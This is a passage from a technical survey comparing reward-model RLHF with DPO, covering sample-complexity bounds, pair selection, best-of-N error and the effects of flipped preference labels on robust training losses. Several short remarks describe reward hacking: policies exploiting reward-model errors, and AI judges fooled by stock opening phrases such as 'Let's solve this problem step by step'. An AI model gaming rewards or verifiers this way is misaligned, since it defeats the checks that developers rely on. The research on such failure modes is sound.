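$$\text{reward-model route: }\;\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+D,\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\;\frac{d_P}{\beta n}+D,$$

leaving out coverage factors and logarithms. The full bound for the reward-model route also contains an exponential factor like the one in Zhu and colleagues' result.

*D* is the reward lost to regularisation. A policy that stays close to the reference policy can't put all its probability on the best responses, even when those responses are known exactly. *D* can differ between the two policies, and it is at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

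The table compares the other terms for *d_R* = *d_P* = 4,096 and β = 0.1, with all constants set to 1.

| Comparisons | Reward-model route, √(*d_R*/*n*) | DPO, *d_P*/(β*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 4.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 410,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

DPO's term is larger until *n* reaches *d*/β², about 410,000, and smaller after that. Even then, DPO isn't necessarily the better choice, because *D* doesn't shrink as *n* grows. If the best policy has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference, *D* can be as large as 0.2, which is five times DPO's other term at a million comparisons.

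Lowering β reduces *D* but raises *d_P*/(β*n*). With a million comparisons and a divergence of 2, the best β for DPO is about 0.045, and the two terms add up to 0.18. In general, the best β is proportional to √(*d_P*/*n*), so DPO's total error shrinks as √(*d_P*/*n*), no faster than the reward-model route's. In this theory, β can be zero for the reward-model route because its estimation error doesn't depend on β. In practice, developers keep β above zero to limit reward hacking.

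A policy trained on a reward model with the same fixed β should also approach the regularised optimum at the faster rate. Its shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is β times its KL divergence from the optimum, as the derivation of DPO showed, and near the optimum that divergence grows with the square of the reward error. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, overrating the best response by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012 points, while overrating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.0049. Squared reward errors shrink in proportion to *d*/*n*, so the shortfall should too. Nika and colleagues' bound for the reward-model route holds for any β, including values near zero, where the faster rate disappears.

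The more meaningful difference between the two bounds is therefore the number of features. If a policy needs many more features than a reward, DPO must learn more from the same comparisons. Nika and colleagues expect this gap mainly in tasks with several steps, where a good action depends on what happens later.

They also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. The reward-model route then has an extra error that more data can't remove, while DPO's extra error shrinks if the developer lowers β as *n* grows. But the comparison is uneven, because they assume that the policy can still represent the optimum even though the reward model can't represent the true reward.

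### Why a policy may have more to learn

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two routes with unlimited and then limited data. In the simplest case with limited data, each complete response has one list of features, and the same weights describe both the reward and the optimal policy. The two routes then need the same number of comparisons.

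When a real policy picks an early token, it has to take into account how the response is likely to continue. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each token by exp(*q*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the last token, *q* is the reward of the complete response. For earlier tokens,

$$q(\text{token})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{next token}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q(\text{next token})/\beta}\Big].$$

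This is a value function: a kind of average of future rewards, weighted by what the reference policy would write next.

Suppose responses have two tokens and the reward depends only on the second, with 2 for a good token and 0 for a bad one. The reference policy writes a good second token 50% of the time after first token A and 10% of the time after B. With β = 1, *q* is 1.43 for A and 0.49 for B, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by 2.6. A reward model only has to learn that a good second token is worth 2 points, while the policy also has to learn which first tokens tend to lead to a good second token.

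The policy in the reward-model route also faces this second task of learning which beginnings lead to good responses, but it learns this during reinforcement learning, from responses that it generates and the reward model scores. Only DPO has to learn it from the judges' comparisons. DPO's disadvantage may be smaller in practice than in the theory, since a pretrained policy already has some information about how its own sentences tend to continue.

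### How much a sparse reward could save

Shi and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem with a two-token task. The true reward is

$$r(a,b)=\beta\,w^{\top}\psi(a)+\beta\,e_1^{\top}\psi(a,b),$$

where *a* and *b* are the tokens, ψ is a list of *d* features and *e*₁ picks out the first feature. Only *k* of the *d* weights in *w* are not zero, so the reward is sparse. The proof gives both routes the correct weights for the second token, which leaves only the first token's weights to estimate. For the reward model, those weights are *w* and therefore sparse. For the policy, the value function adds the effect of possible second tokens, and in the constructed task this makes all *d* weights matter.

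The squared error in the score differences can then be as low as order *k* log *d*/*n* for the reward model, compared with order *d*/*n* for DPO. If *d* is 4,096 and *k* is 5% of *d*, then *k* log *d* is about 1,700, and DPO would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons as the reward model, ignoring constant factors.

| Share of weights that matter | *k* log *d* | *d* divided by *k* log *d* |
|---|---|---|
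| 4.2% | 1,400 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 1,700 | 2.4 |
| 7.5% | 2,600 | 1.6 |
| 12% | 4,100 | 1.0 |

The 4.2% and 7.5% figures come from earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite, in which reward models trained on a fixed network needed only those shares of their weights. The advantage disappears at 12%.

The saving also depends on how the developer fits the reward model. Ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't require a sparse solution, so it must estimate all *d* weights, as DPO does. The estimator that achieves *k* log *d*/*n* is restricted to solutions with at most *k* nonzero weights. There are more than 10^350 ways to choose 205 weights out of 4,096, too many to try them all. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, but the theorem gives it a weaker error bound, of order √(*k* log *d*/*n*).

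For this practical estimator, the theorem doesn't prove any advantage over DPO. The estimator's error bound is smaller than *d*/*n* only when *n* is below about 9,800, but the proof that DPO's error is at least of order *d*/*n* requires *n* to be at least about *d*², or 17 million comparisons. With fewer comparisons, *d*/*n* is only an upper bound, and DPO might do better. The proven advantage applies only to the impractical estimator, and only with far more comparisons than most developers have.

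The result for the policies themselves is even narrower. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on DPO's loss exceeds the upper bound on the reward-model route's loss only between about 17 and 40 million comparisons. The proof also covers only two-token responses, though Shi and colleagues expect the same problem in longer ones, where an early token's value depends on many more possible continuations.

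### The experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons

Shi and colleagues also compared the routes on real preference data. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on 5,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety. They then trained one version with DPO and another with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, each on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. They repeated the experiment with labels for which answer was better overall and for which was safer, using three random seeds.

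With less data, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. Both models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, so the difference was in how well they generalised. Shi and colleagues also cite work on newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in which DPO learned rewards less well than separate reward models did.

These results support the claim that a separate reward model needs fewer comparisons, but they don't show that sparsity is the reason. The theorem's reduction in comparisons depends on a sparse estimator, which the training didn't use. Another possible explanation is that DPO's reward is a sum of log-probability ratios over every token, which may make it noisier or more sensitive to length than a single score. Training a reward model with and without a sparsity penalty on the same data would help separate these explanations. The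 experiment tested only the rewards, and a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy only if the reinforcement-learning stage works well.

### Estimating a policy gradient from comparisons

A developer can also avoid both a reward model and DPO's formula. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, propose changing the policy's weights slightly in a random direction and asking judges whether its behaviour has improved. The current and changed policies each produce *N* runs, and *M* judges compare each pair of runs. If *p_i* is the share of judges who prefer the changed policy's run in pair *i*, the estimated gradient is

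$$\hat g=\frac{d}{s}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma^{-1}(p_i)\right]v,$$

where *v* is the random direction, *s* is the size of the change and *d* is the number of weights in the policy. The function σ⁻¹ turns a win rate into a reward difference, which under Bradley-Terry is the log-odds. The policy then moves in the direction *v* if the average is positive and away from it if the average is negative.

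This method still assumes a latent reward and a known curve relating reward differences to choices, though the curve doesn't have to be logistic. Each pair needs many judges, because the log-odds from a single verdict are infinite. Zhang and Ying cap extreme win rates to keep the estimates finite.

The number of verdicts in their bound is of order

$$\frac{d^8H^3}{\varepsilon^5}\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon},$$

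where *H* is the number of steps in a run and ε is the largest acceptable squared length of the gradient. The eighth power comes from multiplying three requirements. The number of updates grows with *d*, the number of pairs per update with *d*³, and the number of judges per pair with *d*⁴. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the bound by more than 256. For a policy with a billion weights, *d*⁸ alone is 10^72. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a point where small changes no longer help much, which may not be the best policy.

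Zhang and Ying tested the method on a five-by-five grid in which an agent collects rewards over 20 steps and 40% of its moves go in the direction opposite to the one chosen. Each update used a million verdicts, from 1,000 simulated judges on each of 1,000 pairs. The final policy earned an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO.

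Part of DPO's poor result comes from the random moves, which violate an assumption in its derivation. Text generation has no such randomness, because adding a token to a text always produces the same new text. The experiment therefore shows that learning without a reward model can work, but not that it would need fewer comparisons to train a language model. Zhang and Ying list the number of judgements as a limitation and suggest using AI judges.

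### Which pairs to compare

The number of comparisons a reward model needs also depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the accuracy of its ranking depends on two properties of the data. The margin is the true score difference between two responses. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores of all the responses that matter:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f-g)},$$

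where *f* and *g* are any two score functions the model can represent, and Δ is the difference between a function's scores for two responses. If two functions disagree about the test responses but agree on every compared pair, λ is zero and no amount of data can distinguish them.

Their bound on the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly is

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\sup_{m>0}\left[P(\text{margin}\ge m)-\frac{c\,K}{m^2\lambda}\right].$$

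*K* measures how flexible the model is relative to the amount of data, and *c* is a constant. The bound allows for the model misranking every pair with a margin below *m*. The model ranks any other pair correctly unless its estimate of the score difference is off by more than *m*, and the second term limits how often that happens. The result assumes that the model can represent the true scores.

Suppose a developer wants to rank 100 responses of similar quality, each with its own score, using a fixed number of comparisons. The table shows three ways to spread the comparisons.

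| Pairs compared | Number of different pairs | λ | Average squared error, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 2.0 | 1 |
| One response against each of the others | 99 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 99 | 0.001 | 34 |

Comparing every response with one common opponent only doubles the average squared error relative to comparing every pair. In a chain, errors add up across every link between two distant responses, and the average squared error is 34 times as large as when comparing every pair. Dividing by λ gives a factor of about 2,000 instead, because λ describes the score function that is hardest to learn.

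Most preference datasets don't contain even a chain, so their connectivity comes entirely from features shared by responses to different prompts. Pukdee and colleagues' definition covers this case, and they compute λ for small neural networks.

They tested both factors on 16 synthetic items with a two-layer network. Spreading the true scores evenly while keeping their order increased the smallest margins, and the network ranked the items more accurately, especially with few comparisons. In another test, they varied how they sampled the losing items. Sampling mostly easy or mostly hard opponents led to low connectivity, which went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

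Margins and connectivity can conflict. Multiplying all the scores by a constant increased the margins but lowered connectivity. Choosing opponents to raise connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large but made little difference when they were small. A developer also can't measure margins directly before fitting a reward model, because they depend on the true scores, which the model is supposed to estimate.

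### When only the order matters

Finding the order of the scores may take far fewer comparisons than estimating their sizes. In the example with a 99.9% win rate, 20 comparisons were enough to find the better response, but estimating the gap between the scores took about 16,000. Sriraman and Block (2026) apply this distinction to best-of-*N* sampling in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

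Sriraman and Block measure a reward model by its pairwise error, the share of pairs of typical responses that it puts in the wrong order. A pair tied in only one of the two sets of rewards, true or estimated, counts as half an error. Earlier work used the squared difference between estimated and true rewards. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the model outputs 0, 3 and 10, the pairwise error is zero, but the average squared error is 22.7. Best-of-*N* makes the same choices with either set of scores. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between the two measures can grow exponentially with the largest reward, so they expect pairwise error to be much smaller than squared error when data are limited.

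Pairwise error can be larger than squared error when most responses have almost equal rewards, because tiny errors can reverse their order. In one of Sriraman and Block's constructions, 90% of responses are nearly tied, and the pairwise error stays above 20% even as the squared error gets arbitrarily close to zero. These reversals matter little if the goal is a high average reward, but they change the win rate if judges can detect the small differences.

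For best-of-*N*, Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, compared with any chosen target policy π*, is at most of order

$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where ε is the pairwise error. The last term measures how much of the target policy's probability exceeds *M* times the reference policy's, so it falls as *N* grows and good responses become easier to find. The first term rises with *N*, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. With ε at 1%, the first term passes 1 at about 22 samples, before constants, and the guarantee becomes empty.

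They also prove that, with the right *N*, no other way of choosing among sampled responses can have a much better guarantee than taking the one with the highest score. To stop performance from getting worse as *N* grows, they suggest choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the responses, ranked by score.

The average reward can fall sharply even when the pairwise error is small. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, but the reward model scores it above all the others and ranks the rest correctly. Its pairwise error is 0.2%. Best-of-10 would choose a dangerous response 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point. If such a response has a true reward of −1,000, the average reward falls by about 10 points.

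Sriraman and Block's guarantee also doesn't extend to standard RLHF, because the KL-regularised objective depends on how far apart the scores are. Rank-based methods such as GOPO need only the correct order within a group, so they might need fewer comparisons than GRPO with the same reward model. However, the guarantee covers only selecting among finished responses, not repeatedly updating a policy.

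## What do wrong labels do to each route?

The bounds on sample complexity assume that every label correctly records a judge's preference. Real datasets contain wrong labels, and the damage depends on how many there are and which comparisons they affect.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest errors are random flips, where each verdict has the same chance of being reversed, as when an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. Near-tie errors fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, where even a careful judge has little basis for choosing. Other errors depend on a feature of the responses, such as length. Position bias depends on which response the judge saw first.

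A flip records the opposite of what the judge thought, unlike an honest minority opinion, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for.

Some errors that depend on features favour one kind of response. Suppose a judge adds 1 point to the log-odds of the longer answer, and the shorter answer is really 0.5 points better. The shorter answer should win 62% of the time, but this judge picks it only 38% of the time. A reward model and DPO can both fit these labels perfectly by learning to favour length. More comparisons from the same judge only make the learned bias more precise, and held-out comparisons from that judge won't reveal it. Other feature-dependent errors make labels less reliable without favouring either response, for example if annotators lose concentration when both answers are long.

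### What random flips do to a Bradley-Terry fit

If A really beats B with probability *p*, and flips reverse a share *e* of verdicts, A wins in the data with probability

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p.$$

If 20% of the labels are flipped, a true 90% preference for A over B appears as 74% in the data. The fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it does for any flip rate below 50%. With β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.8, instead of 9 with clean labels. With enough data, the gap shrinks equally in both routes, because DPO and the reward model fit the same likelihood. The effect is similar to raising β, so a developer could offset part of it by lowering β.

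A lower β can't undo all of it, because flips shrink large gaps much more than small ones.

| True win rate | True gap | Win rate with 20% flips | Fitted gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 80% | 1.38 | 20% |

This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A scores 6 points above D, B scores 2 above C, and C scores 3 above D, so A is 1 point better than B. Judges compare only those three pairs, as often as the developer likes. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the fitted gaps are 1.38 for A over D, 0.99 for B over C, and 1.22 for C over D. That puts B 2.20 points above D, and therefore ahead of A. Each compared pair keeps its order, but the preferences no longer follow the Bradley-Terry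 model as they did before the flips.

### Why flips do more harm with limited data

Flipped labels weaken the signal in each comparison but leave the comparison just as random. For closely matched responses, a flip rate of *e* multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy by 1/(1−2*e*)². The multiple is 2.8 at a 20% flip rate, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

Most preference datasets also have only one label per pair, so there are no other labels for that pair to outweigh a wrong one. The model has to learn from similar pairs that the label is probably wrong, and a large network that trains for long enough can memorise the label instead. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this more likely, because the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability produce the largest corrections.

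### Robust versions of the DPO loss

Two simple variants of DPO assume a fixed flip rate ε. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for a recorded comparison and ℓ′ the loss with the winner and loser swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises (1−ε)ℓ + εℓ′. Robust DPO (rDPO) minimises

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on clean labels. A label is correct with probability 1−ε and flipped with probability ε. In the average, the terms in ℓ′ (the loss on the flipped label) cancel, and the coefficients of ℓ (the loss on the correct label) sum to ((1−ε)² − ε²)/(1−2ε) = 1.

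This guarantee applies to the average over many labels. On a fixed dataset, rDPO's loss has no minimum, because widening the gap on any recorded pair, even one with a flipped label, always lowers the loss. With ε at 20%, cDPO stops widening a gap once the predicted win rate reaches 80%, which limits memorisation. But with unlimited data, cDPO shrinks the gap in the first example further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

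Two newer methods give less weight to labels that look wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as length. It then fits the recorded labels with the formula for *p*′ above, so that the policy can keep the larger, clean gap. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss. At the default setting, the new loss is 2*p*³ − 3*p*², where *p* is the predicted probability of the recorded winner. One wrong label can raise this loss by at most 1, while it can raise DPO's without limit.

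The table shows how strongly each method pushes the recorded winner up relative to the loser, with ε set to 20% for methods that use it. The methods differ in scale, so the ratio between the two columns matters more than the numbers themselves.

| Method | Model agrees with the label (90%) | Model disagrees with the label (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.23 |
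| FA-DPO | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, in DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO, a flipped label keeps its influence on training however low a probability the model gives it. In Hölder-DPO, that influence falls to zero as the probability falls. But a label the model gives a low probability may be right, and then the model can learn little from it. Methods that discount such labels therefore need to judge labels well from the start. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, FA-DPO won 83% of comparisons when they trained its flip detector first and 53% when they didn't.

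### How much flips hurt DPO in practice

Xu and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers better than those of the model before preference training.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
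|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| SimPO | 65% | 30% | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| cDPO | 88% | 57% | 62% | 38% | 49% |
| rDPO | 77% | 83% | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| FA-DPO | 89% | 89% | 83% | 88% | 79% |

With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's implicit reward still ordered 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, but the policy's win rate fell by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, accuracy fell from 68% to 52% as the flip rate rose to 40%, while the win rate went from 67% to 64%, with a dip in between. A policy's accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much wrong labels have damaged the answers it generates.

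Xu and colleagues used a simple model of each pair's features to choose which labels to reverse, rather than choosing at random, and they reversed every label that scored above a threshold. Nearly all the labels on the affected kinds of pair were therefore wrong, so training on similar pairs reinforced the error instead of correcting it. cDPO and rDPO assume a fixed flip rate, which doesn't describe this pattern. FA-DPO's detector had the same mathematical form as the model that produced the flips and used some of the same features, which probably made this test easier for it than real annotation errors would be. FA-DPO's lead also held for larger policies on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B won 69% of its comparisons when trained with FA-DPO and 56% when trained with DPO. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 59% and 35%.

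Fujisawa and colleagues tested truly random flips on OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 gave these win rates:

| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The formula that exactly corrects the average loss did no better than plain DPO here, perhaps because it doesn't prevent memorisation. Even with 40% of the labels wrong, the policies won more than half their comparisons. The data and opponents differ from those in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the theory that random flips do less harm than the same number of errors on one kind of pair.

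### Reward models trained on wrong labels

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the reward-model route with labels for single responses rather than pairs. They converted ratings into "good" or "bad", flipped 20% of the training labels, and trained small networks on fixed embeddings. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the scores the model predicts for similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit worst, up to roughly the estimated share of errors.

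On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM lowered the average squared error on clean test labels from 0.089 to 0.057 and the average absolute error from 0.273 to 0.074. Shrinkage could explain much of this gap, so the reward model may not be much better. With 20% of labels flipped, a well-calibrated model gives a certainly good response 0.8 and a certainly bad one 0.2. Its squared error is 0.04 and its absolute error 0.2, even if it ranks every response correctly. GRPO, which Pan and colleagues used to train policies on these rewards, removes differences in overall scale.

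The gains for the policies were smaller. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 72.7% with the ordinary reward model to 74.5% with SelectiveRM. On FFT, a second test, it rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

None of these three studies trains both routes on the same wrong labels, so they can't show which route suffers more. One practical advantage of a separate reward model is that, in principle, a developer can check it against a small set of clean comparisons before any policy learns from it. The developer can also change how it handles noise, as Sun and colleagues did when they replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a classifier. But any errors left in the reward model affect every new response it scores, and the policy can learn to exploit them. DPO has no separate reward model scoring new responses, but its policy learns directly from the text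 of wrongly preferred answers.

### The same shrinkage in reinforcement learning

Flips also weaken training that uses wins and losses directly. If each verdict has a probability *e* of being wrong, its expected value is the correct value times (1−*e*) − *e* = 1−2*e*. Averaging over opponents doesn't change this factor, so Yu finds that random flips multiply the expected update by 1−2*e*. In a group of eight, a response that should beat all the others has a correct advantage of 1. With 20% random flips, its advantage has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.3.

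Rewards of 0 or 1 behave in almost the same way. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider a checker that accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. The expected reward is then

$$\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^*,$$

where *r** is the correct reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term, so the update in Dr. GRPO shrinks by a factor of 1−ρ⁺−ρ⁻. If both error rates equal *e*, this is 1−2*e*, exactly as for comparisons.

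Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise changes. With both error rates at 20%, the expected update on a question that the policy answers correctly half the time shrinks to 60% of its size without noise. On a question with a 10% success rate, it shrinks to 41%, because wrong rewards increase the standard deviation most when nearly all the answers deserve the same reward.

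El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and deliberately corrupted the rewards. "Corrected" means they subtracted ρ⁺ from each reward and divided the result by 1−ρ⁺−ρ⁻.

| Wrong answers accepted / right answers rejected | Signal left | Qwen3 0.6B | Corrected | Llama 3.2 1B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 100% | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
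| 5% / 15% | 80% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% / 20% | 70% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% / 30% | 50% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% / 40% | 30% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% / 50% | 10% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every case, but it can't have removed wrong information. Once Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, which is 2 when half the signal is left. This is equivalent to taking larger steps with a weaker KL penalty. That may explain why the corrected Llama model did better in three noisy settings than with perfect rewards. This result suggests that the original settings weren't well tuned. A fair test would tune the step size and β separately for the uncorrected runs.

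Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor and correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They also derive a second correction that requires knowing only how often the verifier rejects correct answers. This second correction equals the noisy reward minus a constant, so it doesn't change the expected direction of the basic policy gradient either. They report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning. If the error rates are constant, those gains must come from changes in scale, baseline or normalisation.

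Wrong labels are easier to correct for when they occur at a constant rate. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which AI judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong solutions that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A policy can learn to use such a phrase, and correcting for the average error rate will not prevent this.

The way errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and compared ways of corrupting 10% of the test results. Reversing every result in a tenth of the groups left the final score at 0.883, against 0.884 with clean rewards. Reversing individual results at random lowered it to 0.852. At this error rate, whole-group errors leave 90% of groups untouched, while random errors would reverse at least one result in 57% of groups of eight. Most of the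 other settings had only one or two runs, but with whole-group errors the loss was still only about 2 points at a 30% error rate.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out over training. But a wrong label in a stored preference dataset stays the same on every pass.

### Is pairwise training inherently robust?

A comparison that is wrong 20% of the time loses as much signal as a 0-or-1 reward whose false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%. This equal loss is evidence against the idea that comparisons are inherently more robust to wrong labels than scores. Comparisons help if judges make fewer mistakes when comparing than when scoring, which depends on the judges and the task rather than on the update.

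The effect of wrong graded scores depends on the type of noise. If a judge's scores vary randomly but are right on average, the expected difference between two responses is still correct, and turning the scores into wins and losses introduces flipped labels. But a comparison limits the damage from one bad judgement, because a response can't lose by more than 1 however extreme its score. Yu tested this with five options whose rewards occasionally took extreme values. Training on wins and losses found the best option in all 20 runs, and training on rewards minus the group mean found it in 18. GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, found it in all 20 too, so that division gave enough protection in that test.

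Yu also proves that some errors do less harm than random flips. If errors become rarer as the true difference between two responses grows, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight, and better responses still get higher expected advantages. Confusing two responses also does little harm when they are nearly equal in quality. Position bias doesn't change the direction of the expected update, as long as the order of presentation doesn't depend on what the policy did.

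To test this, Yu trained policies on the spacecraft-landing task with about 25% of the verdicts wrong. The table shows the average return over ten runs. The critic is the second network described earlier, which predicts the winner from the two landers' current positions.

| Errors | Comparisons alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |
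| Random flips | 70 | 259 |

At the same flip rate, random flips nearly eliminated learning, while near-tie errors had almost no effect. The interval around 70 extends from about −9 to 149, so the runs varied widely.

Yu attributes the collapse to random flips halving the signal, but this can't fully explain it. Position bias, as Yu models it, also affects clear pairs as often as close ones, so at the same flip rate it halves the expected verdict too. Yu also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which restores much of the lost size. The two kinds of error must differ in how they combine across comparisons, perhaps because random flips add independent noise to every verdict while position errors follow a pattern.

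The critic's success fits this explanation, since the critic reduces noise without changing the expected update. The critic is a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same wrong labels, so the best protection in this test came from fitting scores to comparisons. It gave less protection on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm has to swing upwards. The average return with the critic fell from −86 with clean labels to −142 with position bias, and one of the ten runs failed.

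Near-tie errors are harmless only if the policy also sees clear comparisons, which were rare early in Yu's training runs with an AI judge.

### How many labels are wrong in public datasets?

Pan and colleagues estimate that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are wrong. They used Cleanlab, a program that trains a classifier and flags labels that contradict the classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples, and they report no human check of the flagged examples.

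The dataset's training set has about half that many comparisons, so Pan and colleagues seem to have split each one into a "good" response and a "bad" one. If so, the 39% isn't a flip rate. Suppose judges never make mistakes and each comparison is between two random responses. A response better than 70% of the others wins 70% of the time, so even a perfect classifier that is given one response at a time can do no better than predict that a response won if it is better than half the others. Those predictions would disagree with 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct.

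The estimates for other datasets support this reading. The estimated rate is 48% for SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 1% to 6% for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include ratings of individual responses.

Fujisawa and colleagues use whole comparisons to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong. Their method, Hölder-DPO, fits the labels that agree with the data's overall pattern and estimates what share of the data they make up. This estimate can depend heavily on a setting, γ. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the method estimated 24% at the default γ and 44% at a higher one. But its estimates of deliberately added flips in HH_Golden were almost exact when it used the same language model that produced the 25% figure.

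The method also assumes that correct labels are highly predictable, so it can flag honest minority opinions and near ties as errors. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged comparisons, they often found that both responses had answered a harmful request, in which case the label may be neither right nor wrong. Removing the flagged pairs still raised the win rate of every method they tested, so these pairs were probably poor training data even if their labels weren't wrong.

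## Given the same comparisons, which route trains the better model?

Neither route always trains the better model, even with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons. The result depends partly on what the reward model and the policy can represent. A small reward model may be unable to fit the true reward, and a policy with most of its weights frozen may be unable to learn the best behaviour.

### Four cases with unlimited data

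Shi and colleagues work out which route trains the better model when data and computing power are unlimited. They assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they grade each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can reach the optimum | Tie | DPO wins or ties |
| Policy can't reach the optimum | Reward-model route wins or ties | Either can win |

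The tie follows from the derivation of DPO. If the policy model is too weak but the reward model is not, the reward-model route still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO has to fit the judges' win probabilities with the policy itself, and the policy that fits them best may not earn the most reward. Fresh comparisons don't always help. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to speed it up, ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO.

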